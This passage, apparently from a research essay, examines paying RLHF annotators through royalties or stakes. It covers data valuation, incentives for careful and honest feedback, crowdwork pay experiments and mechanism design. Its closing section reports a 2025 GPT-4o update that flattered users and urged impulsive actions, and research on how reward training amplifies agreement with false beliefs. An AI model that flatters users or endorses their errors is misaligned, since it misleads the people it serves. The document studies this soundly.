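A label is also several steps away from revenue. Min and colleagues measured only its effect on the reward model, and even that can be small. In a simulation, they used influence scores to raise a non-expert's agreement with an expert by 15.8%, but the reward model's accuracy rose by only 2.2%. Anyone setting a royalty on revenue would have to trace the effect through the language model to its sales, which also depend on engineering, computing and marketing.

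For text, too, *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues, 2026) describes attribution as "still largely unsolved", partly because companies don't disclose what they train on. A developer has complete records of the feedback it bought, so it could run the calculation, but the annotators could not check the result.

### What happens when pay follows the measurement

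Even a perfect measure of what data contributes can be a poor basis for its price, because sellers may gain by misreporting their costs. *Do Data Valuations Make Good Data Prices?* (Fan, Rotello and Karimireddy, 2025; originally titled *From Fairness to Truthfulness*) studies a market in which each seller reports how much it costs them to supply data. A platform uses the reports to decide how much data to take from each seller, then pays by leave-one-out or Shapley value. In the paper's simulation, a seller whose true cost was 5 did best by reporting 9 under leave-one-out and 8 under the Shapley value.

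A seller can profit from exaggerating her costs because the platform replaces some of her data with other people's. Suppose a lawyer exaggerates her costs, and the platform takes ten fewer hours of work from her and eight more from her colleagues. The model is almost as good as before, so its value with her in the market barely falls. Her leave-one-out payment barely falls either, because it credits her with work that her colleagues did.

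Under other payment rules, sellers do best by reporting honestly. One, the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule, subtracts the extra costs that other sellers bear, so the lawyer gains nothing by shifting work onto them. It still requires training a separate model for each seller, with that seller's data left out. Fan and colleagues also proved that if the buyer's valuation is private too, no rule can ensure all of honest reports, voluntary participation, an efficient outcome and payments covered by the buyer's money at once. An AI developer usually does know more than anyone else about what data is worth to it.

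These results concern lies about costs, which is a different problem from annotators changing their answers to earn more. They matter most for experts who quote their own rates, because a routine annotator who sees a posted wage isn't asked to report a cost.

*Compensation Design* (Anagnostides, Bhawalkar and colleagues, 2026) does not rely on people reporting their costs. In its model, meant mainly for content creators, a platform announces a payment rule and a budget, and each person decides whether to take part. An outcome is stable if nobody who joined wants to leave and nobody who stayed out wants to join. When payments are based on the Shapley value, sometimes no stable outcome exists, but when they are proportional to leave-one-out value, one always exists as long as each person's cost is below the budget and extra contributors add less and less.

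Suppose the developer applies the leave-one-out rule to A, B and C with a budget of 8, and taking part costs each person 1. If all three join, A and B get nothing, so one of them leaves. If B leaves, A's payment rises to 6. B then has no reason to return, and C stays because C is paid 2. The developer has avoided paying for a duplicate, but A and B were equally good, and only chance decided which of them earned 6.

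Anagnostides and colleagues proved that stable outcomes under this rule achieve at least about half the value the developer could have obtained if it had known everyone's costs, provided each cost is small compared with the budget. No fixed rule that ignores costs can guarantee more. The Shapley rule gives a similar guarantee if people keep adjusting their decisions over time without settling. But these results assume diminishing returns, which may not hold when several people judge the same answers. In the majority-vote example, the second annotator added nothing and the third added 8.4 percentage points. A rule that drove out the second annotator for adding nothing would also prevent the third from adding anything.

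Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Fairshare Data Pricing for Large Language Models*, are more optimistic about paying by measured value, and they count human annotators as sellers. In their framework, both sides see an estimate of how much each dataset would improve the model, and the seller sets the price. They find that developers do better in the long run by accepting this price, because underpaid sellers stop supplying data. That conclusion depends heavily on sellers reacting strongly to low pay, but the workers Dube and colleagues studied on Mechanical Turk hardly reacted at all. The simulations also used tasks with right or wrong answers, such as maths problems, medical diagnosis and physical reasoning.

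Developers and data owners also don't usually see the same estimates of what the data is worth. He, Yang and Zhao (2026) modelled a market for training text in which developers can test data by experiment, while its owners have only a rough idea of its quality. The developers buy the underpriced datasets and keep the difference between price and value. An annotator would be in at least as weak a position as those owners. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) proposes tamper-evident records of each valuation, which would let her confirm that nobody had altered the result, but not that the test was fair.

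### Pricing groups instead of people

In 2026 the economist Glen Weyl and Raul Castro Fernandez suggested pricing whole categories of content instead of setting individual prices, in *How AI Companies Can Pay Fair Rates for the Content They Need*. They accept that the valuation methods researchers have proposed so far are impractical, but argue that developers already produce the two things needed to price categories.

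One possible measure of contribution is the data mixture, the proportions in which a developer combines sources of training data. Suppose a developer has 10 billion words of journalism and 60 billion words of online comments, and trains on the journalism four times and the comments once. Journalism then makes up 40% of the mixture. If the developer divided payments in proportion to the mixture, each word of journalism would earn four times as much as each word of comments.

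The developer's scaling laws, which predict how much a model improves with more data or computing power, can be combined with economic theory to help estimate how much of the model's value to credit to data as a whole. For example, if 1% more data raised the model's value by 0.2%, economists might credit data with 20% of that value. If the model were worth $50 million, data would be credited with $10 million, of which $4 million would go to journalism and $6 million to comments.

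The method takes little extra work because it uses figures that developers need anyway, but it is crude. As *How Much Is a Dataset Worth?* (2026) points out, scaling laws measure the value of data by its size, without accounting for what is distinctive about each piece. Two million comparisons about headaches would be valued the same as one million about headaches and one million about tax law. The mixture corrects for this only between categories the developer has chosen to separate.

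Weyl and Castro Fernandez wrote about publishers, authors and artists, and their method would need some changes to work for annotators. Feedback is used later in training than most text, so its share of the text mixture doesn't measure its value. But a developer could fit a scaling law for feedback by training reward models on 10,000, 20,000 and 40,000 comparisons and measuring the improvement. In place of the text mixture, it could use the mixture of feedback, such as the proportions of medical, legal and programming comparisons.

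The exact Shapley value also becomes practical to compute when there are only a few specialisms. Five specialisms form 31 possible combinations, so the developer would need to train 31 reward models instead of a trillion. The developer and the annotators would have to agree on the specialisms in advance, because nurses could gain by splitting into two categories, just as an annotator could by opening two accounts. Within each specialism, the developer could divide the money by accepted hours, as Karya does with resales. A second account would then earn an annotator nothing extra unless the vendor accepted copied work, though someone would still have to monitor effort.

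Safety feedback is the hardest category to price by formula. Comparisons that train a model to refuse dangerous requests may reduce its revenue, and a developer needs far fewer of them than of ordinary comparisons. A formula based on revenue could therefore assign a negative value to the people who made them, and one based on their share of the training mixture could assign very little. The parties would have to agree on a fixed share for safety work, and they could not determine its size by measuring the model's earnings.

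## Whether a stake makes feedback more careful

A developer can avoid measuring contributions by splitting a royalty equally, but an equal split gives each annotator almost no financial reason to be careful. Suppose 1,000 annotators share 1% of a model's revenue, and one of them adds $1,000 to that revenue by spending an extra hour on careful work. The annotators' pool grows by $10, and she receives one cent. If she values that hour of effort at $1, she ends up 99 cents worse off. But if all 1,000 did the same, with the same result, each would receive $10. Each annotator does best by leaving the careful work to the other 999, so a purely self-interested group would do very little of it.

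Paying by measured quality changes this. If the developer could tell which annotator had added the $1,000 and gave her the whole 1%, she would earn $10 instead of one cent, at no extra cost. But the improvement comes entirely from the measurement. A developer that can measure care could pay a $10 bonus at the end of the week, and the annotator wouldn't have to wait for the revenue or worry that the model might fail.

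Dilution matters less in small groups. If ten lawyers shared the licence fees from their rubrics equally, an hour's work by one of them that added $1,000 in fees would earn each of them $100. They could also read one another's rubrics and complain about careless ones, which 1,000 strangers on a platform can't do.

### Paying for effort that nobody can see

Careless feedback is hard to detect because most comparisons have no correct answer. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, model the problem as a contract between a company and an annotator. The annotator chooses what proportion η of the comparisons to consider carefully, and in effect answers the rest at random. More care takes more effort. The company can't observe η, but it can inspect some of her answers and base part of her pay on the result.

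The company could instead base her pay on how good the finished model is, roughly as a royalty would. Liu and colleagues think it is nearly impossible to judge one annotator this way. The developer mixes her comparisons with other people's, and often with AI-generated data, then scores the model on dozens of measures. The scores arrive long after she finishes the work, and nobody knows exactly how the quality of comparisons affects them. Her pay would depend mostly on other people's care and the developer's decisions.

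An expert could check an annotator's answers, but careful people also disagree with each other. If 60% of careful people would choose answer A, a careful annotator would agree with a careful expert 52% of the time, and an annotator who tosses a coin would agree 50% of the time. On three of the four real datasets that Liu and colleagues examined, a company would have to inspect roughly 100 to 500 answers per annotator to tell careful work from careless work with reasonable confidence. For someone who does 1,000 comparisons a week, that could mean a few hundred checks every week. A company that could pay experts for that many checks might as well hire them to do the comparisons.

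Liu and colleagues suggest showing annotators some comparisons twice. In their main simulations, an annotator who always concentrates gives the same answer both times in about 99% of cases, while one who always guesses does so in 50%. For comparisons on which careful people split 80 to 20, the paper's formulas imply that one repeat gives about 30 times as much information about a fairly attentive annotator as one expert check.

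But people can be consistent without being careful. Someone could pass a consistency check by always picking the longer answer, or by remembering what she chose the first time. A careful person may also answer inconsistently because she has no settled view. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) that this is common for the value judgements that matter most in alignment. When they removed highly inconsistent annotators from existing feedback data, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts. Paying for consistency could therefore change what a model learns, even if nobody works any harder.

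Once it has a way to check answers, the company has to turn the results into pay. Under a two-level contract, it pays a base wage and adds a fixed bonus if enough of the inspected answers pass. Under a linear contract, pay rises steadily with the proportion that pass. Both leave the company worse off than if it could observe η directly, mainly because annotators dislike having their pay depend on luck and want more money in return. With *n* inspected answers, Liu and colleagues prove that the company's shortfall is

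$$\text{two-level: } \Theta\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{I\,n\log n}}\right) \qquad\qquad \text{linear: } \Theta\!\left(\frac{1}{I\,n}\right)$$

Here *I*, the Fisher information, measures how much one inspected answer reveals about the annotator's care, and Θ means that the shortfall shrinks at this rate, ignoring constant factors. If the company inspects 400 answers instead of 100, its shortfall falls to a quarter under the linear contract but only to about 44% under the two-level one. No contract can improve on the linear contract's rate. The two-level contract does worse because an annotator who knows the pass mark will take only enough care to expect to clear it narrowly, so she sometimes misses the bonus through bad luck.

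Economists have long known that someone who doesn't mind risk and bears the full gain or loss from her work takes the right amount of care without extra monitoring. An annotator who needs the money for rent and whose stake pays a thousandth of 1% of the revenue is far from meeting either condition.

### Test questions with known answers

Companies can also mix "golden questions", which have clear answers, into the ordinary work and pay a bonus for getting them right. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, tried this with 90 people on Prolific, a website that recruits research participants. Each person chose the safer answer in each of nine pairs. Two of the pairs were golden questions, and anyone who got both right received a bonus worth half the base payment. The golden questions looked like the others for 45 people, while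 the other 45 saw them marked as attention checks, with an instruction to select a particular answer.

| Golden questions | Accuracy on the other seven: passed both | Accuracy on the other seven: failed at least one |
|---|---:|---:|
| Looked ordinary | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Announced as a check | 90.3% | 83.3% |

The disguised questions were somewhat better at identifying careful annotators, although a gap of 11 percentage points is less than one question in seven. The researchers suggest that disguised questions may also encourage more careful behaviour. The experiment can't show that, because it had no comparison group without the bonus. The other seven questions also had fairly clear answers, so the results may not apply to close calls.

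Bonuses for accuracy become expensive when annotators check suggestions from an AI that is rarely wrong. Suppose checking a suggestion takes effort that an annotator values at 5 cents, and always catches a mistake. If the AI is wrong one time in ten, she needs a bonus of at least 50 cents per correct answer to make checking worthwhile. If it is wrong one time in a hundred, she needs at least $5, because accepting every suggestion would already make her right 99% of the time. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves that under any payment rule based only on accuracy, the cost of keeping people attentive grows without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero.

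Their solution is to plant mistakes. If the developer deliberately shows a wrong suggestion on one item in ten and pays the annotator 50 cents for each one she corrects, she has a reason to check however good the AI is. The bonuses cost an average of 5 cents per item. The planted mistakes have to look like real ones, or she will check only those. A royalty can't be fixed this way. When the AI is nearly always right, careful checking rarely affects revenue, so even an undiluted share would give her little reason to do it.

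Ordinary users are harder still to monitor. *Users as Annotators* (2025) points out that contracts, performance tests and golden questions are not feasible for anonymous people who click on answers. If a million users shared 1% of revenue equally, a user whose careful feedback added $1,000 to revenue would receive a thousandth of a cent of it.

### What happened when researchers changed the pay

Most experiments on pay and quality in online work predate today's language models and use tasks with right answers. In 2009 Mason and Watts offered workers on Mechanical Turk different fixed payments per task and let them do as many tasks as they liked. Workers who were paid more did more tasks but no better work, according to *Volunteering vs. Work for Pay* (Mao, Kamar and colleagues, 2013). The better-paid workers also thought their work was worth more, which may be why they tried no harder.

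Later experiments found that pay can improve quality, but only on some tasks. In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015) asked 1,000 Mechanical Turk workers to proofread an article containing 20 planted spelling mistakes. Everyone could earn a base payment of 50 cents. Some were also offered another $1 if they found at least 75% of the mistakes other workers had found. These workers found 1.3 more mistakes on average than workers with no bonus. An unconditional extra $1 had the same effect, but the total cost per worker was $1.50, compared with 97 cents for the conditional bonus.

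Surprisingly, even unconditional money helped. Ho and colleagues think workers feared that the customer would reject poor work and pay nothing, so a larger payment gave them more to lose. Among workers without a bonus, those promised the base payment for finding a single mistake found 1.5 fewer mistakes than those not promised it. Ho and colleagues suggest that workers in the earlier studies had less reason to fear rejection because the tasks were easy or the instructions made clear what was expected. An annotator's royalty would have this effect only if she could lose it through careless work.

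The size of the bonus mattered too. A 5-cent bonus made little difference, and larger bonuses brought diminishing improvements. This may explain why *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets* found that bonus size alone affected neither effort nor quality. Its smallest bonus was already four times the base payment, and every worker was offered one. But workers whose bonus rose between two similar tasks did better on the second, and those whose bonus fell did worse. These bonuses were immediate, but a royalty that fell from $300 one quarter to $200 the next might discourage annotators in a similar way, even if $200 was still generous.

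Ho and colleagues also tried three other tasks. A bonus helped people spot differences between pictures, but it made little or no difference when 220 people copied out handwriting or when 400 people transcribed heavily accented speech. The handwriting task was easy enough that most people did well without a bonus. People transcribing speech got only about 75% of the words right, so they had room to improve but may not have been able to. People who spent longer did better in the two tasks where bonuses worked, but not in the other two.

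Extra effort improves some kinds of alignment feedback more than others. An annotator can find more errors in a long medical answer by looking up each claim, so a bonus might help. Spending another minute on two poems probably won't make her much better at judging which is more moving. A developer could cheaply test whether effort helps on a given task by paying a few dozen people a flat rate and checking whether those who take longer give better answers, though for matters of taste it would first have to decide what "better" means.

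Mao and colleagues compared paid workers with volunteers from the Planet Hunters project, who look for planets around distant stars. A planet passing in front of its star causes a brief dip in the star's brightness. The researchers added simulated dips to real data so they would know the right answers. They randomly assigned 356 Mechanical Turk workers to three kinds of pay, each set to come to roughly $5 an hour.

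| Who did the work | Seconds per graph | Marked dips that were real | Real dips found |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Volunteers | 50 | 65.6% | 51.8% |
| Workers paid per dip marked | 28 | 63.5% | 48.5% |
| Workers paid per graph | 21 | 66.0% | 45.4% |
| Workers paid per minute | 35 | 71.3% | 49.7% |

None of these workers earned more for being right, but those paid by the minute took over 60% longer on each graph than those paid by the graph, and were more accurate. Volunteers did about as well as paid workers overall and did better on the hardest graphs, although they used a different interface and may have spent some of their time on extra questions. Many volunteers were keen amateur astronomers, so the result shows that unpaid people can be careful when they care about the purpose. A developer that wants more careful feedback might start by paying by the hour instead of by the comparison.

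A newer experiment suggests that clear instructions improve accuracy more than bonuses do. In *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2023) had 307 people label images for £4.50. Some received precise rules, others incomplete rules or vague standards, and some in each group could earn another £3 for accuracy. Accuracy was 14% higher with precise rules than with vague standards, but only 3% higher with the bonus. The group with both did best, at about 87%, and took the longest. Precise rules are easier to write for images than for questions of tact or politics, where they would replace much of the judgement the developer is paying for. But a developer whose instructions are unclear would probably gain more from rewriting them than from offering a royalty.

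### Keeping skilled annotators

The best argument for a stake is that it could keep good annotators from leaving. An experienced lawyer knows the guidelines and the model's usual mistakes, while the developer may have to discard weeks of her replacement's work. Even if a stake made nobody more careful, the average quality of feedback would rise if the best people stayed.

The Fairshare model of Zhang and colleagues gives a mathematical version of this argument. In their market simulations, a seller's chance of returning after each sale equals the fraction of the fair price she received. The fair price is the lower of what the data is worth to the buyer and the most the buyer can afford.

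Suppose data is worth 2 to a developer in each period, the fair price is 1, and the developer values each period's gains 5% less than those of the period before. If it pays the fair price, it gains 1 each period, for a total of 20. If it pays half, it gains 1.5 each period, but the seller has only a 50% chance of staying after each one, so the expected total is about 2.9. Paying half yields a larger expected total over the first two periods, but paying the fair price yields more over three or longer.

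Low flat rates are especially damaging because they underpay the best people most. If a platform pays everyone $20 an hour, an annotator whose fair rate is $25 has an 80% chance of staying for another period under this rule, while an expert whose fair rate is $80 has a 25% chance. After three periods, the annotator has about a 51% chance of still being there and the expert has less than 2%. A later version of the paper, *Fairshare Data Pricing via Data Valuation for Large Language Models* (2025), puts more emphasis on this loss of high-quality sellers and the resulting damage to models.

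Zhang and colleagues assume this response rather than observing it. They also assume that underpayment drives away more people in every period. At the elasticity of 0.1 estimated for Mechanical Turk, halving pay would reduce the workforce by about 7%. If those people left once and everyone else stayed, the developer would gain about 1.4 per period at half pay, compared with 1 at full pay. The model is more plausible for experts than for routine annotators with few alternatives.

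And the model only supports paying people more, which a developer can do through wages. Whether a stake would keep annotators depends on what happens to it when they leave. A royalty that an annotator has already earned and will receive wherever she works gives her no reason to stay. Meade's labour shares would, because they end when a worker leaves, but that also means they are not a lasting claim. A common compromise in company share schemes is vesting, under which people have to stay for a set time before the stake is theirs to keep.

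Suppose a developer employs 100 experts, half of them leave each year, and replacing each one costs $5,000 in recruitment, training and discarded work. If a stake that vested after a year cut the number leaving from 50 to 30, the developer would save $100,000 a year, or $1,000 per expert, and would benefit as long as the stake cost less than that. A cash bonus for staying a year might work just as well, and experts could value it more easily. The stake makes more sense when the developer is short of cash or when experts are more optimistic about the model than outside investors are. It would give someone hired for a six-week project little incentive to stay, unless work on later projects counted toward vesting.

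### What worker-owned firms can show

If stakes reliably made people work better, worker-owned firms should perform well. OnLabor reports that these firms have higher survival rates, which is encouraging, but survival is an indirect measure of care. For example, worker-owners might keep a struggling firm open by accepting lower pay for a year, where outside investors would close it.

Even successful worker-owners do not always receive more for working harder. Partners in the law firms that divided earnings by age presumably had other reasons to be careful, such as their reputations and colleagues who would notice poor work. They also expected to work together for decades. Annotators on a platform often don't know one another, and secrecy clauses may prevent them from discussing their work. The lawyers' cooperative that licenses rubrics would resemble a law firm much more than thousands of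 annotators sharing a royalty would.

Large productivity gains are possible without ownership. When the Safelite Glass Corporation switched from paying workers by the hour to paying them for each car windscreen they installed, productivity rose by 44% and workers earned more, according to a study that Mao and colleagues cite. Safelite could count windscreens and had a policy that discouraged poor work. The quality of feedback comparisons is harder to check than their number, so paying for each one could produce a lot of hurried answers. The Planet Hunters workers who were paid for each graph worked fastest and found the fewest real dips.

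No published study appears to have compared feedback from annotators given a stake in a model with feedback from annotators given cash of equal value. In the 2017 survey, Mechanical Turk workers said whether they would accept a stake, not whether they would work more carefully if they had one. So owning part of a model might make annotators feel responsible for it, an effect the one-cent calculation leaves out.

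A developer could test this by randomly dividing experts into three groups. One would receive $100 an hour, another $100 plus a $10 bonus for passing quality checks, and the third $100 plus a royalty worth about $10 an hour on average. Some royalty holders would be told they share a pool with nine other people, and others that they share one with 999. The small pools should produce more careful work than the large ones if dilution is the main problem, but about equally careful work if a sense of ownership matters more. The experiment would have to run for months to show whether the best people stay.

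## Whether a stake changes the answers people give

A stake might also change which answer an annotator picks. Suppose a user asks a companion chatbot whether six hours of chatting a day is too much. Answer A suggests seeing friends more often, and answer B invites the user to keep talking. An annotator who thinks A is better but earns a royalty on the chatbot's use has a reason to pick B. A say over the model creates a temptation to exaggerate instead. An annotator who wants chatbots to discourage heavy use might honestly prefer A but overstate how strongly she feels, so that her opinion outweighs other people's.

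Someone who earns a wage and doesn't mind how the model turns out has no reason to do either, though she also has less reason to care whether she picks the better answer. She may still feel pressure to guess what most people will say if the client treats anyone who disagrees with the majority as wrong.

### How exaggeration works

Three people rate an answer out of ten. Their true scores are 4, 4 and 7, so the mean is 5. If the third person reports 10 instead of 7, the mean rises to 6, which is closer to her true score. The median, the middle of the three scores, is 4 either way. If a developer used the median, she would gain nothing by exaggerating, but the developer would also ignore how good she thinks the answer is. *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Hao and Duan, 2024) compares such raters to weather forecasters who overstate the chance of rain so that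 their forecast has more influence on a combined prediction.

Most alignment feedback is a choice between two answers, which leaves less room to exaggerate. But an annotator can still exaggerate by choosing more consistently than her real preferences would lead her to. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, picking the briefer answer 73% of the time implies that she scores it 1 point higher, while picking it 99% of the time implies a gap of 4.6 points. If her honest rate were 73% and she raised it to 99%, a developer that estimated each annotator's preferences separately would conclude that she cares more than four times as much about brevity as she does.

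She could also lie about a quality she doesn't care about. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that works like this. One annotator cares only about brevity and another only about caution. Answer A scores 0.5 on both qualities, while answer B scores 0.75 on brevity and 0 on caution. A is worth 1 in total to the two annotators and B is worth 0.75, so a developer that wants the highest total trains the model towards A. But if the first annotator pretends to dislike caution as much as she likes brevity, A seems to be worth nothing to her. The reported total for A falls to 0.5 while B's stays at 0.75, so the developer trains the model towards B. She gains 0.25 and the other annotator loses 0.5.

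### What one dishonest annotator can do

Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that, under one existing training method that tries to maximise people's total benefit, a single strategic annotator can in the worst case ruin the result for everyone else. In a simplified version of their example, ten annotators each value answer A at 1 and answer B at 0. An eleventh gets nothing from A and 0.1 from B. If the method accepts values up to 11 and she reports 11 for B, B beats A by 11 to 10. She gains 0.1, and the others lose a total of 10.

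One remedy is a strategyproof method, under which nobody gains by misreporting. But Kleine Buening and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions, any fully strategyproof method with *k* annotators achieves at most 1/*k* of the best possible total benefit in the worst case, or 2.5% with 40 annotators.

The proof relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a result about elections from the 1970s. Under this theorem, if a voting rule can elect at least three different candidates and nobody can ever gain by voting dishonestly, the rule must be a dictatorship that always elects the same voter's favourite. The argument then goes as follows:

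1. Treat each possible answer as a candidate and each annotator as a voter. An annotator gets a benefit of 1 from her favourite answer, almost 1 from her second choice and almost nothing from the rest.
2. A strategyproof training method would also work as a strategyproof voting rule on these answers.
3. By the theorem, the method must either obey one annotator or limit itself to two answers.
4. If only two answers can ever win, there are cases where everyone dislikes both, and the total benefit is close to zero.
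5. If one annotator is a dictator, there are cases where her favourite is almost worthless to everyone else.

The table shows a case with three annotators. Each has a different favourite, but they all have the same second choice.

| Answer | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Annotator 3 | Total benefit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Favourite of annotator 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Favourite of annotator 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
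| Favourite of annotator 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Shared second choice | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 2.97 |

A dictator would pick her own favourite, for a total of 1, about a third of what the compromise would achieve. Choosing the dictator by lottery doesn't help, because every favourite has the same total. A later version of the theorem also covers methods that involve chance.

This is a worst case, and the theorem needs at least three possible outcomes. In a majority vote between two answers, nobody can gain by voting for the one they like less. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) builds on this kind of vote. People have no reason to misreport if they only pick a side on each question and the developer settles each question separately. In the paper's model, ordinary RLHF approaches such a rule, provided that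 annotators always pick the answer they prefer and the training questions are like those users will ask. If 60 of 100 annotators prefer A, the trained model gives A 60% of the time, as though each answer came from a randomly chosen annotator. An annotator who already picks A every time can't do anything more to raise that share. So when Anthropic reduced the ratings on its eight-point scale to plain choices, it also removed an opportunity to exaggerate.

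The disadvantage is that a mild preference counts as much as a strong one. If 99 people slightly prefer an answer that badly harms the hundredth, the model will usually give it. Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that the resulting loss can be arbitrarily large, but it was modest in four sets of real choices, about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers. Developers can train a model to favour high-scoring answers much more strongly than a 60–40 split would suggest, so this result may only partly apply to real training.

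### A cautious median

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method that does better under extra assumptions. It estimates how much each annotator values each quality of an answer, such as brevity or caution, with a margin of error. It then takes the median across annotators for each quality, and chooses the model behaviour that does best if the true values are the least favourable ones within those margins.

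This method makes a model as cautious as possible if the median annotator wants more caution. An annotator who also wants more caution then already gets the result she wants, so overstating her view achieves nothing. If the median annotator wants less caution, overstating her view still doesn't move the median. An annotator who overstates could still gain a little from errors in the estimates, but the limit on this gain halves if each annotator makes four times as many comparisons.

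This works only if the developer can adjust each quality independently, which is often unrealistic because an answer can hardly become both shorter and more detailed. Each annotator's comparisons also have to cover a wide range of possible behaviour, and those of a lawyer who rates only legal answers would not. Finally, the guarantee relies on the median approaching the average as more people take part, which happens if opinions are spread evenly around the average. But if two-thirds of a large group say 4 and a third say 7, the median stays at 4 and the average at 5.

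The theorems assume that people care about the finished model, which fits most paid annotators badly, since someone who rates answers for six weeks may never use it. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes annotators as strategic once they understand how the developer combines their answers, but a platform annotator rarely learns what others chose or which comparisons the developer kept. The theorems also measure success by the annotators' own total benefit, which matters to the public only if the annotators are representative of it.

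A vote on the model would make these assumptions more realistic, because it would attract people who care about the result and give them a reason to learn the rules. The radiologists' union that wants models to refer more patients to radiologists fits the theorems' assumptions much better than an annotator on a general platform does.

A median can also fail if people want influence for its own sake. In Hao and Duan's model, raters give feedback repeatedly, and each wants the system to rely on her as much as possible. Only the middle report counts under a median rule, so the raters all end up reporting the same number, whatever they believe. A royalty based on influence would encourage raters to seek influence in this way, and so undermine the median, which is one of the best defences against exaggeration.

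### Payments that make honesty worthwhile

Payments can also discourage lying. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) considers a company that trains one model for several groups with different preferences, such as hospitals in the same city. Each group reports what it wants, and the company maximises the groups' total benefit without moving the model too far from its starting point. If nobody pays, groups can almost always gain by misreporting, for example by understating how much they like their least favourite answer.

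The solution is a version of the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule. Group *i* pays

$$p_i = W_{-i}(\text{model trained without } i) - W_{-i}(\text{model trained with } i)$$

where *W*<sub>−*i*</sub> is the other groups' total benefit, less a penalty for changing the original model. Each group therefore pays for what its influence costs everyone else.

Suppose a model can write either brief or detailed medical notes. Two hospitals each value detailed notes at $3,000. If a third hospital values brief notes at $7,000, the model writes brief notes. The other two lose $6,000 between them, so the third pays $6,000 and is $1,000 better off. If brief notes were worth only $5,000 to the third hospital, it could still get them by claiming $7,000, but it would pay $6,000 and lose $1,000. It does better to report $5,000, accept detailed notes and pay nothing.

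If, instead of facing a charge, any hospital whose report changes the model received a $2,000 royalty, the hospital that values brief notes at $5,000 would gain $7,000 by exaggerating. A hospital with no preference could earn $2,000 by pretending to have a strong one. A royalty based on influence thus rewards the exaggeration that the charge penalises.

Annotators could still earn money despite this charge. Sun and colleagues proved that, for many common training rules, a payment always makes honesty the best policy only if it equals their charge plus an amount that does not depend on the person's own report. A developer could therefore offer each annotator a fixed fee of $100 and deduct, say, $6 if her answers changed the model in a way that left other people worse off. But adding a royalty that rises with her influence would give her a reason to lie.

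The argument is strongest when feedback expresses what people want. When a lawyer instead points out that an answer misstates the law, her influence benefits everyone else, so it would be odd to charge her for it. Paying her for a measured improvement could make sense if the developer had an independent test of accuracy. But if her royalty depended only on how far her labels moved the model, she would earn just as much for making it worse.

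The groups that Sun and colleagues study are also customers who want the language model, not workers. In experiments with a small language model, one group wanted harmless answers and the other wanted funny ones. Exaggerating got a group more of what it wanted, but raised its charge enough that honesty was the better choice. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) adapts the same rule to people who give comparisons instead of exact values. That is closer to what annotators do, but the paper is about dividing up resources.

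Other payments suit annotators who don't care about the result and might not bother to answer honestly. *Carrot and Stick* (Chen, Feng and Yu, 2024) combines bonuses and penalties that depend on what other people report, so nobody needs to know the right answer. For example, an annotator who picks A over B could earn $1 if a colleague preferred a third answer, C, to B, but lose $1 if another colleague preferred C to A. If people prefer C to B 70% of the time and C to A 40% of the time, she earns 30 cents on average. If she had picked B, she would have lost 30 cents.

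Honesty is her best policy under such a scheme if the others are honest too, but a royalty could outweigh the payment for honesty. In this example a lie costs her 60 cents on average, so she would still lie if that raised her royalty by a dollar. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, point out that the usual schemes of this type also rely on people valuing every extra point equally. Someone who needs a certain score to keep her job might not. The paper proposes a stricter scheme that also works for such people when there are two possible answers.

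### The pull towards what pleases

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, encouraged their doubts and anger, and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. Some expert testers thought the model seemed slightly off, but most test results looked good and the users who tried it liked it, so OpenAI released it. Three days after finishing the release, it began withdrawing the update.

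The episode shows that what people like in the short term can be a poor guide to what is good for them, though it doesn't show what a royalty would do, because these users had no financial stake. An annotator with a share of revenue would have a reason to rate answers by what she expects users to like, even when her own judgement differs. OpenAI could at least compare users' ratings with other signals and with its testers' doubts. If the people behind those signals also earned more when users were pleased, the developer would have fewer independent warnings.

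Even a slight preference for flattery can have a large effect after training. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse how this happens when a user states a false belief. In the simplest case, where all agreeing answers get one score and all corrections another, training changes the odds that the model agrees as follows:

$$\text{odds after training} = \text{odds before} \times e^{\beta\Delta}$$

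Here Δ is how much higher the reward model scores agreement, and β is how strongly training favours high scores. If annotators prefer agreement 55% of the time, Δ is about 0.2. Training would then raise a model's rate of agreeing with false beliefs from 20% to 23% when β is 1, but to 65% when β is 10.

Shapira and colleagues tested how common the problem is in publicly available reward models. For each of many factual questions on which the user was wrong, they had the models score 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for about 30% to 40% of the questions. Selecting the highest-scoring answers made flattery more common on these questions and less common on the others.

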